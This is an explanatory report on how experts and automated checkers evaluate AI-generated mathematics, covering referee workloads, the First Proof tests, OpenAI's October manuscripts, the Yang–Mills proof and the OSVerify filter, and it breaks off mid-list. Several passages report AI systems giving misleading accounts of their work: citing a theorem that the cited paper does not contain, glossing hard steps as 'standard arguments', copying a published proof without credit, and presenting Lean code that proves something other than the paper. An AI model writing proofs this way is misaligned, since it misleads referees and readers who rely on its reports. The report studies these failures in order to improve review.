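# How people can evaluate scientific theories and formal frameworks that AI produces in large numbers

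## What must be checked in an AI-generated theory, and why expert time runs short

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts in mathematics, as Xie recounts in *What the Machine Invented* (2026). An expert needs anything from a few hours to several weeks to read such a manuscript. Mathematics is the most dramatic case, but other fields face the same problem. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that people can now generate thousands of theories for a single scientific problem, and that the bottleneck has become verifying and evaluating them.

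Scientists have several tools for that work. Journals send papers to referees, who are experts in the same speciality. Software can filter out obvious failures, and a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Laboratories can test predictions. These tools require vastly different amounts of time and money, and no single one can establish everything worth knowing about a candidate. A candidate here is any theory, hypothesis, proof or axiom system put forward for evaluation.

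### Theorems, empirical theories and axiom systems

A theorem is a statement that follows from given assumptions by logic alone, and its proof is the argument that gets from the assumptions to the statement. Whoever checks a theorem has to check the proof, because examples are weak evidence when a claim covers infinitely many cases and a single failure makes it false. Suppose someone proposes as a theorem that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from zero. The formula gives a prime for each of the first 40 values, from n = 0 to n = 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

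An empirical theory is a set of claims about how the world behaves, from which people can derive predictions. For example, if a pendulum's swing time grows with the square root of its length and does not depend on the weight of the bob, a pendulum four times as long should take twice as long to swing. Someone has to test this by timing two pendulums, because reading the theory can't settle it. A careful experimenter will also notice that wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones, so the theory holds only for small swings. Evidence can support an empirical theory over some range of conditions, but it never proves the theory conclusively.

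An axiom system is a list of starting assumptions. Together with a precise language and rules of inference, it makes up a formal framework, in which a person or a machine can derive statements mechanically. For example, three axioms about "less than" might be that nothing is less than itself, that if a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c, and that for everything there is something greater. The whole numbers satisfy all three. A fourth axiom, that there is something greater than everything else, looks as harmless as the others but contradicts them. If g is this greatest thing, then some h is greater than g, by the third axiom. But h is also less than g, because g is greater than everything else. By the second axiom, g is then less than itself, which the first forbids.

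In standard logic, a contradiction in the axioms makes every statement provable. A referee who checked only the proofs in such a system could find every one valid. The referee therefore also needs to check whether the axioms as a whole are consistent (free of contradictions) and whether they describe anything that someone wanted to describe.

Candidate theories often combine these elements. For example, a computational physics paper may contain a derivation, a program and a claim about nature. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, sort the checks for such work into layers. Machines are best at checking equations, units and code, and they often help determine whether a numerical method converges. Assessing whether the model fits observations, and whether a rival explanation fits equally well, still depends heavily on expert judgement.

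### Five questions

For any candidate, an evaluator has five things to find out:

1. Is it valid? (Does the proof establish the theorem, or the evidence support the hypothesis?)
2. Does the check match the claim? This is fidelity: whether the thing that a tool or a test checked says the same as what the author asserted.
3. Is it new?
4. Does it matter to the field? This is significance.
5. Does anyone understand it?

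A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. In the prime formula example, the result is valid but lacks fidelity. A computer that tests n = 0 to 39 correctly finds that the first forty values are prime, but that isn't the claim. A proof assistant can likewise verify the wrong statement if the one in its formal language differs from the one in the paper.

Novelty must also be checked, because a result that an AI presents as new may already have been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that the model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had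 found published work that Bloom had missed. Finding such work is useful, but it doesn't make the results new. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public record of 24 automated research systems and found a reported method of verifying novelty for only 38% of them.

A theory can easily be valid and new but worthless. For example, an equation that correctly gives the product of two random thirty-digit numbers is true and almost certainly new, but nobody needs it. Most dull mathematics is harder to recognize than that, so judging significance takes someone who knows the field.

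A result can also be correct and important but written up in a way that fails to impress experts. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a report in Polish on the strain that AI papers put on the preprint server arXiv, relays an example from the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss of a paper that correctly solved a long-open problem but was still described as "basically makeshift". Bad writing also makes validity harder to check, because experts can't vouch for an argument they can't follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician who tried to read the AI solution to a favourite problem found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

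Leading mathematics journals already separate some of these questions. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all journal editors, and collected more than 100 referee reports. The most prestigious journals first ask senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on a paper's importance. An editor asks someone, often a younger mathematician, to check the proofs only if that opinion is favourable. The quicker task therefore comes first, as a well-informed reader can judge importance in little time, while checking the proofs may take weeks.

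### When checking is easier than finding

People hope to keep up with large numbers of AI-generated theories because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes takes 23 attempts, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Adding two digits to the number makes the search roughly ten times as long in the worst case and barely lengthens the multiplication.

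The pair of factors is a certificate, a piece of data that lets a reader confirm an answer without repeating the search. A fully formal proof is also a certificate, because every line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule and a small program can check each step. The amount of checking depends on the length of the proof and the size of its steps, not on how hard the proof was to find. Programs that come with a test of their output have a similar advantage. Ding and colleagues rank these kinds of checks, with formal verifiers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement, weak signals and the opinion of another AI model at the bottom.

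Mathematicians write most proofs for each other and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, because a proof with every step written out would be too long to take in. Errors can go unnoticed in the omitted steps. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that finding the mistake in such a proof takes as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and can take decades. Greiffenhagen cites the best-known modern example, in which two referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem and emailed him daily.

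A paper usually takes longer to produce than to check, but the reverse can be true when AI is the author. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that results in its October release took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A human referee will usually need longer than that to read the paper.

One objection is that AI can do the reading too. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, answers that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority of an institution that answers for a decision. This is a good answer for chemistry but a much weaker one for pure mathematics, where, as DeBardeleben agrees, the whole cycle of search and checking can run on a computer. In mathematics, whether AI can do the reading depends on how reliable it is as a reader.

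*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how the mathematician Q. Tang used AI to write a proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. One model drafted the proof and another reviewed it, after which OSVerify, an automated checker that runs on leading models, found a major error. The first model repaired the proof. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. Although a machine found both errors, a person who saw only the three clean reviews would have had no way of knowing that the proof was still wrong.

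Some empirical theories are also hard to check because they make few testable predictions. String theory, a candidate theory of all the fundamental forces, is the standard example. In 2026 King's College London announced that AI had made it testable through calculations across millions of versions of the theory. The blog post *HEP-TH and AI* dismisses the announcement as hype. If physicists cannot agree on whether a theory is testable, refereeing another paper about it will not settle whether the theory is valid. Meanwhile, according to the post, submissions in high-energy theory were about a third higher in 2026 than in earlier years, and 49% higher in August than a year before.

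### How many hours the reading takes

Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that refereeing a mathematics paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though many had spent far longer. One called 50 hours on a paper "not unusual", and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Reinstein (2025), in *Inside The Unjournal*, reports similar figures for an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. Its evaluators spend 9.6 hours on average, with a median of 8 and a range from 3 to 32.

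It is then simple to estimate how long a batch of manuscripts will occupy a field:

months = (manuscripts × reports per manuscript × hours per report) ÷ (specialists × hours each gives per month)

We can estimate how long specialists would need to review October's 722 manuscripts by assuming one report per manuscript and nine hours per report. Greiffenhagen found that one report is normal in mathematics because a second reader would have to repeat so much work. We also assume that 300 specialists each give one eight-hour day a month. The number of specialists and the time they give are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

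| Hours per report | Reports per manuscript | Total hours | Months for 300 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 6,498 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 2 | 12,996 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 36,100 | 15 |
| 50 | 2 | 72,200 | 30 |

Checking the whole collection would take mathematicians under three months. They could manage that if it happened only once and every paper were average.

Monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to arXiv's own figures in Boboris (2026), *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The server capped submissions per author on 1 October, but submissions still reached a new record of 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Nee and colleagues point out that if reviewers' total hours stay fixed and output grows by a factor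 of k, the time available for each manuscript falls to 1/k of what it was, so a doubling cuts nine hours to four and a half.

The total hours available for review can grow with the number of authors, since people who write papers can also referee them. In mathematics, Nee and colleagues count 42,236 new submissions from January to August 2026, up 33.6% on the same months of 2025, while the number of active authors rose 17.2%, to 58,930. They do not claim to know how much of the growth AI caused. If every submission got one nine-hour report and all active authors shared the work equally, each author's share over those eight months would still be trivial, rising from about 5.7 hours in 2025 to 6.5 hours in 2026.

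Expert time runs short because the work of checking a paper can't be shared among all mathematicians. One editor told Greiffenhagen that for some papers perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details, and those five also have to agree to review. NISO (2026), a standards body for publishers, summarises data from ScholarOne, a manuscript system used by journals in many fields. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, although the pool of reviewers had grown by 54%. If each of the five experts accepts with a probability of 22%, independently of the others, the chance that all of them decline is 0.78⁵, or about 29%. An important paper will do better, because experts want to read it. For an ordinary one, an editor has a good chance of finding no competent referee, even though thousands of other mathematicians have time to spare.

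The nine-hour average also depends on referees rarely reading a proof line by line. They look for the steps that seem new or suspicious, and they go easier on authors with a good record in the area. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the process would break down if referees treated every paper as strictly as one by a new PhD. After more than 90 reports, Rowland (2024) admits in *How to referee a math paper* to usually being unable either to certify a paper as correct or to find an error.

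The shortcut works because a human author has spent months on the paper, knows it better than any referee could, and will be embarrassed if it is wrong. A manuscript that a model wrote in an afternoon may have no such author. Its referee has less reason to skip the steps that look routine, so nine hours is probably too low an estimate. At 50 hours a report, the October manuscripts alone would keep those 300 specialists busy for more than a year.

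## What expert referees find when they read AI-generated results

Several groups of experts spent hours reviewing AI-written mathematics in 2026, and they reported success rates from under 2% to 90%. Most of that spread comes from which system wrote the answers, who picked the problems, and whether the count includes problems on which the AI made no progress.

### Seven hundred "open" Erdős problems

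Thomas Bloom's website, the source of the confusion over GPT-5's ten "solutions", collects the conjectures that Paul Erdős left behind. At the end of October 2025, it listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open, according to Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

In January 2026, Feng and colleagues reported running Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, on the whole open list of 700 conjectures. An AI first screened the answers in ordinary mathematical language rather than in a proof assistant, and human experts then evaluated those that remained. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the team counted 13 problems as addressed. Eight of these already had a published solution, and the solutions to the other five were "seemingly novel".

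The agent therefore addressed 1.9% of the problems and apparently solved 0.7% for the first time. These rates are for an agent from around the start of 2026, so they are a poor guide to current systems, but the study is still useful because it counts the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that announced AI solutions are usually "a numerator without a denominator". For their test, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, favouring interesting and difficult ones. Five AI models each had a budget of $300 per problem, and a solution counted only if it was written in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Solving two problems from that selection is probably a greater achievement than the agent's 13 from the whole list.

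The experts working on the 700 problems had to decide what each problem meant as well as check the arguments. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives ambiguous wording and scattered literature as two reasons why many of these problems stayed open for so long.

The wording of a question can change its answer. Suppose a list includes the question of whether there is a set of whole numbers in which no two members differ by a perfect square. Read literally, the answer is yes, because {1, 3} is such a set. But the person who asked almost certainly meant a set that contains some fixed share of all whole numbers, and Hillel Furstenberg and András Sárközy proved independently in the 1970s that no such set exists. If an AI offers {1, 3}, a referee can check every step of its proof and find no error, even though the AI misread the question.

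Checking the literature takes even longer, because to show that a result is new, someone has to search everywhere it might have appeared and find nothing. Erdős's problems are spread over many disorganised sources, and Sawhney and Sellke say that mathematicians have wasted much effort on problems that others had already solved. Their searches with GPT-5 found published solutions to some problems and partial progress on ten others.

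Even a well-organised search for earlier work can miss the right source. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that one of these problems, number 397, had been a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Few experts would search old contest papers for the solution to a research problem. When a search finds no earlier solution, a careful evaluator therefore calls the result only "seemingly novel".

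### First Proof

For First Proof, a series of tests that began in February 2026, a group of mathematicians collects problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. An AI therefore can't find the answers in the literature, and the referees know that each problem has a solution.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted a first batch of ten questions that anyone could try. Each question had a human proof of roughly five pages or less, and the organisers kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. They deliberately kept this batch informal, specified no formal grading scheme, and said that people should not treat the list as a benchmark.

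As a result, nobody can say exactly how many of the ten problems the AI systems solved. Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that they collectively solved at least six, but that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet and it was often unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Even expert review did not settle how many of OpenAI's own ten attempts were correct. Based on experts' feedback, the company first thought that six probably were. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six, as The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports, and OpenAI lowered its count to five.

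For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited 30 referees. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Four systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems whose known human proofs were up to eight pages long. Three were harnesses, programs that call one or more AI models many times and have them check and revise their answers. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt per problem. Two or three referees read each answer without knowing which system had written it.

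Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked them to choose among four grades:

- essentially flawless, where any disagreement is about style
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that takes significant work to repair
- reject, for a strategy that nobody can clearly salvage

Referees who were unsure whether an answer needed minor or major revisions were to choose minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the problem and would not need to see the correction. A correct and comprehensible answer could not be graded lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

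One system failed to answer one problem because of a server error, which left 39 answers. The editors' decisions come out as follows:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
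| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

If the top two grades count as a pass, 17 of the 39 answers (44%) passed. One of the best was ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about a randomly driven heat equation. It used a different approach from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

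An answer could pass without being complete. The task in Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The human authors had proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although it may well hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for two infinite families of values, one of them apparently new, but missed the connection to an older conjecture that the human proof relies on. Its answer still received a verdict of minor revisions because what it proved was correct.

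At least five of the 19 rejected answers included an admission that they were incomplete, which saves a referee a lot of time. Two others were attempts to prove the opposite of the truth. The dangerous answers looked finished. In one, ChatGPT deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove. It credited the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. The deduction was valid, so a referee who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong.

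ChatGPT's answer on the heat equation had a less visible flaw. The proof needed a property to hold at every point, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only at almost every point. This allows exceptions on a set of measure zero, and handling those exceptions was the whole difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate this error.

The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest ones, often with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation that did not support the claim. Human authors usually omit the easy steps, so experienced referees learn to treat an omission as a mild sign that the step is safe. That instinct is wrong for AI-written proofs, so referees should check the gaps first.

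An answer could also be correct without being honest scholarship. Several correct answers to Richard Schwartz's problem on a variant of the Möbius band closely followed Schwartz's own published proof, and one reproduced its terminology and labels, partly line by line, without citing it. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected that submission immediately if it had come from a human, but it passed with minor revisions under First Proof's rules.

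The editors' summaries mention few open disagreements among the referees. For one answer, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions". For another, the referees debated whether a gap called for major revisions or rejection. They spent a long time trying to fill it and concluded that the missing claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected the answer. Neither disagreement affected whether an answer passed.

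That is reassuring, but the conditions for agreement were unusually good. Unlike the single referee of an ordinary mathematics paper, these referees sat in the same building, could ask each other questions about the mathematics (though they were told to reach their own judgements), and could compare each answer with a human solution.

Even so, the work was slow. Thirty referees working two eight-hour days spend 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours on each answer, and no answer was longer than 12 pages. Mohammed Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding of the exercise was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Referees of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would not even have human solutions to compare them with.

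### The third batch, and why the scores do not add up

The third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems on problems whose human proofs ran to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, one that anybody can download.

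The organisers introduced negative scores so that systems would submit nothing rather than a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, then a system that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from answering, so it should answer only when p is above one half. Siege declined five of the ten problems and answered three of the other five correctly. Each answer it withheld saved the referees from writing two or three reports. Once systems produce hundreds of manuscripts, that saving could matter more than a few extra solved problems.

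The writing improved much less than the mathematics. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Nine out of ten of ProofCouncil's answers were correct, but a third received negative average scores for exposition.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | anyone | the organisers | the organisers |
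| Expert referees | no formal panel | 30 | 30 |
| Scale for correctness | none | four grades | −1 to 1 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | at least 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct answers in total | no official count | 17 of 39 | 23 of 50 possible |

The best system solved six problems in June and nine in October. OpenAI's model without a harness went from five to seven, while its bill fell from $117 to $36. Adding these columns together would hide this improvement, because the overall share of correct answers rose only from 44% to 46%. One of the October entrants solved nothing and another declined half the problems, which held the overall share down.

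The choice of problems also affects the scores. Before the June test, the contributors tried their candidate problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that made it into the batch. A 44% pass rate on these problems therefore doesn't show how a new model would do on a random sample of research questions. It is even less useful for estimating the base rate among manuscripts that a company has chosen to publish.

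### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI made such a choice on 6 October. It had posed about 4,000 problems to its models and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the top-line results came with a formal proof in Lean. If the same share holds for manuscripts, about 420 of them had no Lean proof of their main result.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, and revised 14. At the end of October, when 719 remained online, Bañuelos (2026) wrote in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that nobody yet knew which were right.

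It is tempting to read 17 corrections in 722 manuscripts as an error rate of 2.4%. But someone has to find an error before anyone can correct it:

corrections = manuscripts × error rate × share that someone reads closely × chance that the reader catches the error

Suppose that all 17 corrections were for real errors, that experts had closely read one manuscript in ten, and that they caught every error in those. The error rate would then be about 24%. If they had instead read half the manuscripts and caught 70% of the errors, it would be about 7%. Both scenarios are invented, but both fit the 17 corrections. A low number of corrections in the first weeks after a large release mostly shows that few people have read the manuscripts.

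One case from the same weeks shows how long close reading can take. On 27 September GPT-6 Astra found a first proof of a conjecture that interested Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study. Bañuelos reports that Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting it at full speed. Kogler then learned that OpenAI had published its own proof, and posted the human-written version four hours later. At eight hours a day, two people working for ten days is about 160 hours, roughly 18 times as long as an average referee report takes. Kogler considers the rewritten paper much better than OpenAI's, but a field could not spend that much time on each of 722 manuscripts.

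### Five physicists and a proof of 1,147 pages

OpenAI arranged for experts to examine its most ambitious result of the autumn, an existence proof for Yang–Mills theory, before releasing it. Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations that physicists use for the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it is well defined without any approximation, and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. According to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI's models wrote the existence proof on 9 September and finished translating it into Lean on 16 October. OpenAI made the result public on 26 October, without claiming to have proved the mass gap.

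OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form an independent committee of expert readers. Gross recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe from Harvard, Igor Klebanov from Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov from Stony Brook, as Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reports. Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem.

On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the five physicists reached this verdict by checking that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponds to the problem, not by working through the prose proof. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147 pages.

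This division of labour is sensible, because if Lean has checked every step, the experts can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement. But it changes what their approval means. The committee vouched that the definitions and statement faithfully express the intended claim, and relied on Lean to check that the proof was valid. Most people will assume that five eminent physicists who accept a proof have followed the argument, but these five openly said that they had not fully done so.

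The committee also complained that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026). The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who wrote the problem description with Jaffe, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have settled the question by the 1990s.

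A critic outside the committee objected to the theorem itself. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* points out that the official description excludes "weak existence (compactness)" as a solution unless the author also establishes properties of the limit, and argues that OpenAI proved only this weak kind. In a compactness argument, mathematicians construct a sequence of approximations and show that these stay within fixed bounds, so some subsequence must converge. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, so it has convergent subsequences, but some converge to 0 and others to 1. A compactness argument can therefore show that a limit exists without showing which one to use or what it is like.

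The objection is about whether the result is faithful to the intended problem. Lean can't check this, so someone who knows what the problem was for has to judge it. Jaffe sat on the committee that accepted the result as the existence half of the problem, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". So the two people best placed to interpret the clause seem untroubled by the objection, though it would help if they explained why.

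The committee held back the prose proof for about a month, and mathematicians disputed that decision. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, which is critical of the committee, describes the assessments released with the proof. The assessments mainly cover whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in the text, and the assessments for two related theories are still highly incomplete.

### Mistakes that careful readers make

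Experts can be wrong when they judge an AI's answers. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test in which physicists wrote 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world-class expert most of a day, and compared several AI models' answers with their own. They marked some of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but after consulting other experts they found that the errors were in their own solutions. After they corrected the key, the model's score was 49 out of 50.

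The physicists found these mistakes in the answer key only because the model's answers differed from it. If both had contained the same mistake, the model's answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have looked again. First Proof had a referee check each human solution before using it, which helps, but it relied on a single referee.

Experts also make the opposite error of accepting wrong proofs. OpenAI's first count in the February test is one example, and *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) concludes from it that a proof that looks convincing at first still needs a specialist's judgement. Later, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, an AI review found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Mathematicians have long made this error with human proofs too. They accepted Alfred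 Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

Adding a second referee helps less when both are experts in the same speciality, because they learned from the same textbooks and trust the same lemmas. Suppose each referee has a 70% chance of catching a given error. If their chances are independent, two referees will both miss it 9% of the time, and three will all miss it 2.7% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, it will get through 30% of the time however many of them read the paper. An AI-written proof that relies on a plausible but non-existent theorem could easily get past them all, since each may half-remember having seen something like it.

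A tidy manuscript with numbered lemmas and a full bibliography no longer shows that somebody worked on it for months. The most convincing of the failed First Proof answers looked like this. *A Human Audit* warns that a collection of favourable reviews can also give a misleading impression that the matter is closed, and says that readers need to know which arguments a reviewer reconstructed and which results the reviewer accepted from the literature. Editors could ask every referee for those two lists, which would take a few minutes to write and would show the next reader where to begin.

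Experts sometimes accept a proof before they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses a proof about quantum parallel repetition that OpenAI produced starting from one of Yuen's papers. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization", and expected to need some time to digest it. A Lean formalization is a far better reason to accept a proof than a well-written introduction, as long as the Lean code and the paper contain the same proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper contain different proofs for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

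## Filtering out invalid candidates before experts read them

Roughly 420 of OpenAI's October manuscripts came without a Lean proof of their main result, and experts don't have time to read them all closely. An AI judge, a language model that grades work or looks for errors in it, can read every candidate first, so that experts read only the ones that pass. The time this saves depends on how good the judge is and, even more, on how rare valid candidates are.

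### Why accuracy is the wrong target

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 candidates are valid. A filter that rejects every candidate is right about the 1,900 invalid ones, so its accuracy is 95%. It is still useless, because it also rejects all 100 valid ones.

A filter that rejects 58% of 1,900 invalid candidates and 5% of 100 valid ones classifies 1,197 of the 2,000 correctly, so its accuracy is only about 60%. But it saves experts 1,102 pointless reviews and loses five good results, which researchers in most fields would consider an excellent trade.

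Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore ignore accuracy and track two rates. The correct-rejection rate (TNR, for "true negative rate") is the share of invalid candidates that the filter discards. The false-rejection rate (FNR, for "false negative rate") is the share of valid candidates that it discards. They set a ceiling on the FNR, such as 5%, and look for the filter with the highest TNR within that ceiling. They call this one-sided verification. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed the same approach for statistical tests in 1933, limiting the more serious mistake and then making the other as rare as possible. Discarding a valid candidate is the more serious mistake here because experts can still catch invalid candidates that pass the filter, but nobody rechecks the ones it discards.

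### How many reviews each valid result costs

Let p be the base rate, the share of candidates that are valid before any checking. Out of N candidates, pN are valid and the filter passes pN(1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − p)N are invalid, and it passes (1 − p)N(1 − TNR) of those. Experts have to review everything that passes. Dividing their total by the number of valid candidates that pass gives

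reviews per valid result kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the review of the valid result itself, and the rest is wasted effort.

With no filter, experts review all 2,000 candidates to find the 100 valid ones, or 20 reviews per valid result. A filter that rejects 35.9% of invalid candidates and 5% of valid ones passes about 1,218 invalid candidates and 95 valid ones, or 13.8 reviews per valid result. A stronger filter that rejects 58.0% of invalid candidates and the same 5% of valid ones reduces this to 9.4. At nine hours per review, experts spend 180 hours per valid result with no filter, 124 with the weaker filter and 85 with the stronger one.

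| Base rate | No filter | TNR 35.9% | TNR 58.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 67.8 | 44.8 |

(Both filters have an FNR of 5%.)

Filtering hardly matters when half the candidates are valid. When only 1% are valid, even the better filter leaves experts with 44 invalid candidates for every valid one. Passing the filter is therefore weak evidence that any particular candidate is valid. In the 5% example, about nine in ten of the candidates that pass are still invalid.

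The formula also treats all reviews as equally long. A filter will tend to remove candidates with glaring errors, which an expert might have rejected in twenty minutes, and pass those with subtle errors, which can take days to review. So it probably reduces experts' hours by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of reviews.

### How OSVerify searches for errors

The figures of 35.9% and 58.0% come from an experiment by Nie and colleagues. The first is for repeated voting, in which one model judges the whole proof many times, and the second is for OSVerify, the automated checker that twice found errors in the AI-written proof of Kamnitzer's conjecture.

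OSVerify is based on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. A referee who has to find the mistake in a ten-page proof must search everywhere, but a referee who gets the note "the lemma on page 6 fails for n = 2" only has to try n = 2. OSVerify gives these two jobs to separate model calls:

1. A model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, and then splits each part again. It stops after two rounds, or earlier if a part is too small to divide. This leaves up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, its halves and its quarters.
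2. For each piece, an error proposer lists possible mistakes. It sees the problem and the full proof, but concentrates on that piece. It has to quote the faulty passage, explain why the step fails and explain how the failure damages the conclusion.
3. An error validator takes one proposed error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error, and the share of "substantial" verdicts is that error's score.
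4. The proof's score is the score of its worst error. OSVerify rejects the proof if this reaches a threshold, which the user sets so that few valid proofs reach it.

The proposer is meant to flag too many possible errors, because a proof is never rejected for an error the proposer misses. The validator then discards the false alarms so that valid proofs aren't rejected.

Nie and colleagues tested the underlying idea with a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen bad item a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5. One model scored 0.68 when it judged whole research-level proofs and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors. The gap is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair because humans labelled the proofs, while another AI, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial.

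### The benchmarks and the results

The team used three sets of proofs:

- Putnam100 has 50 official solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and 58 invalid solutions by AI models.
- Hard2Verify has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, 37 of them valid.
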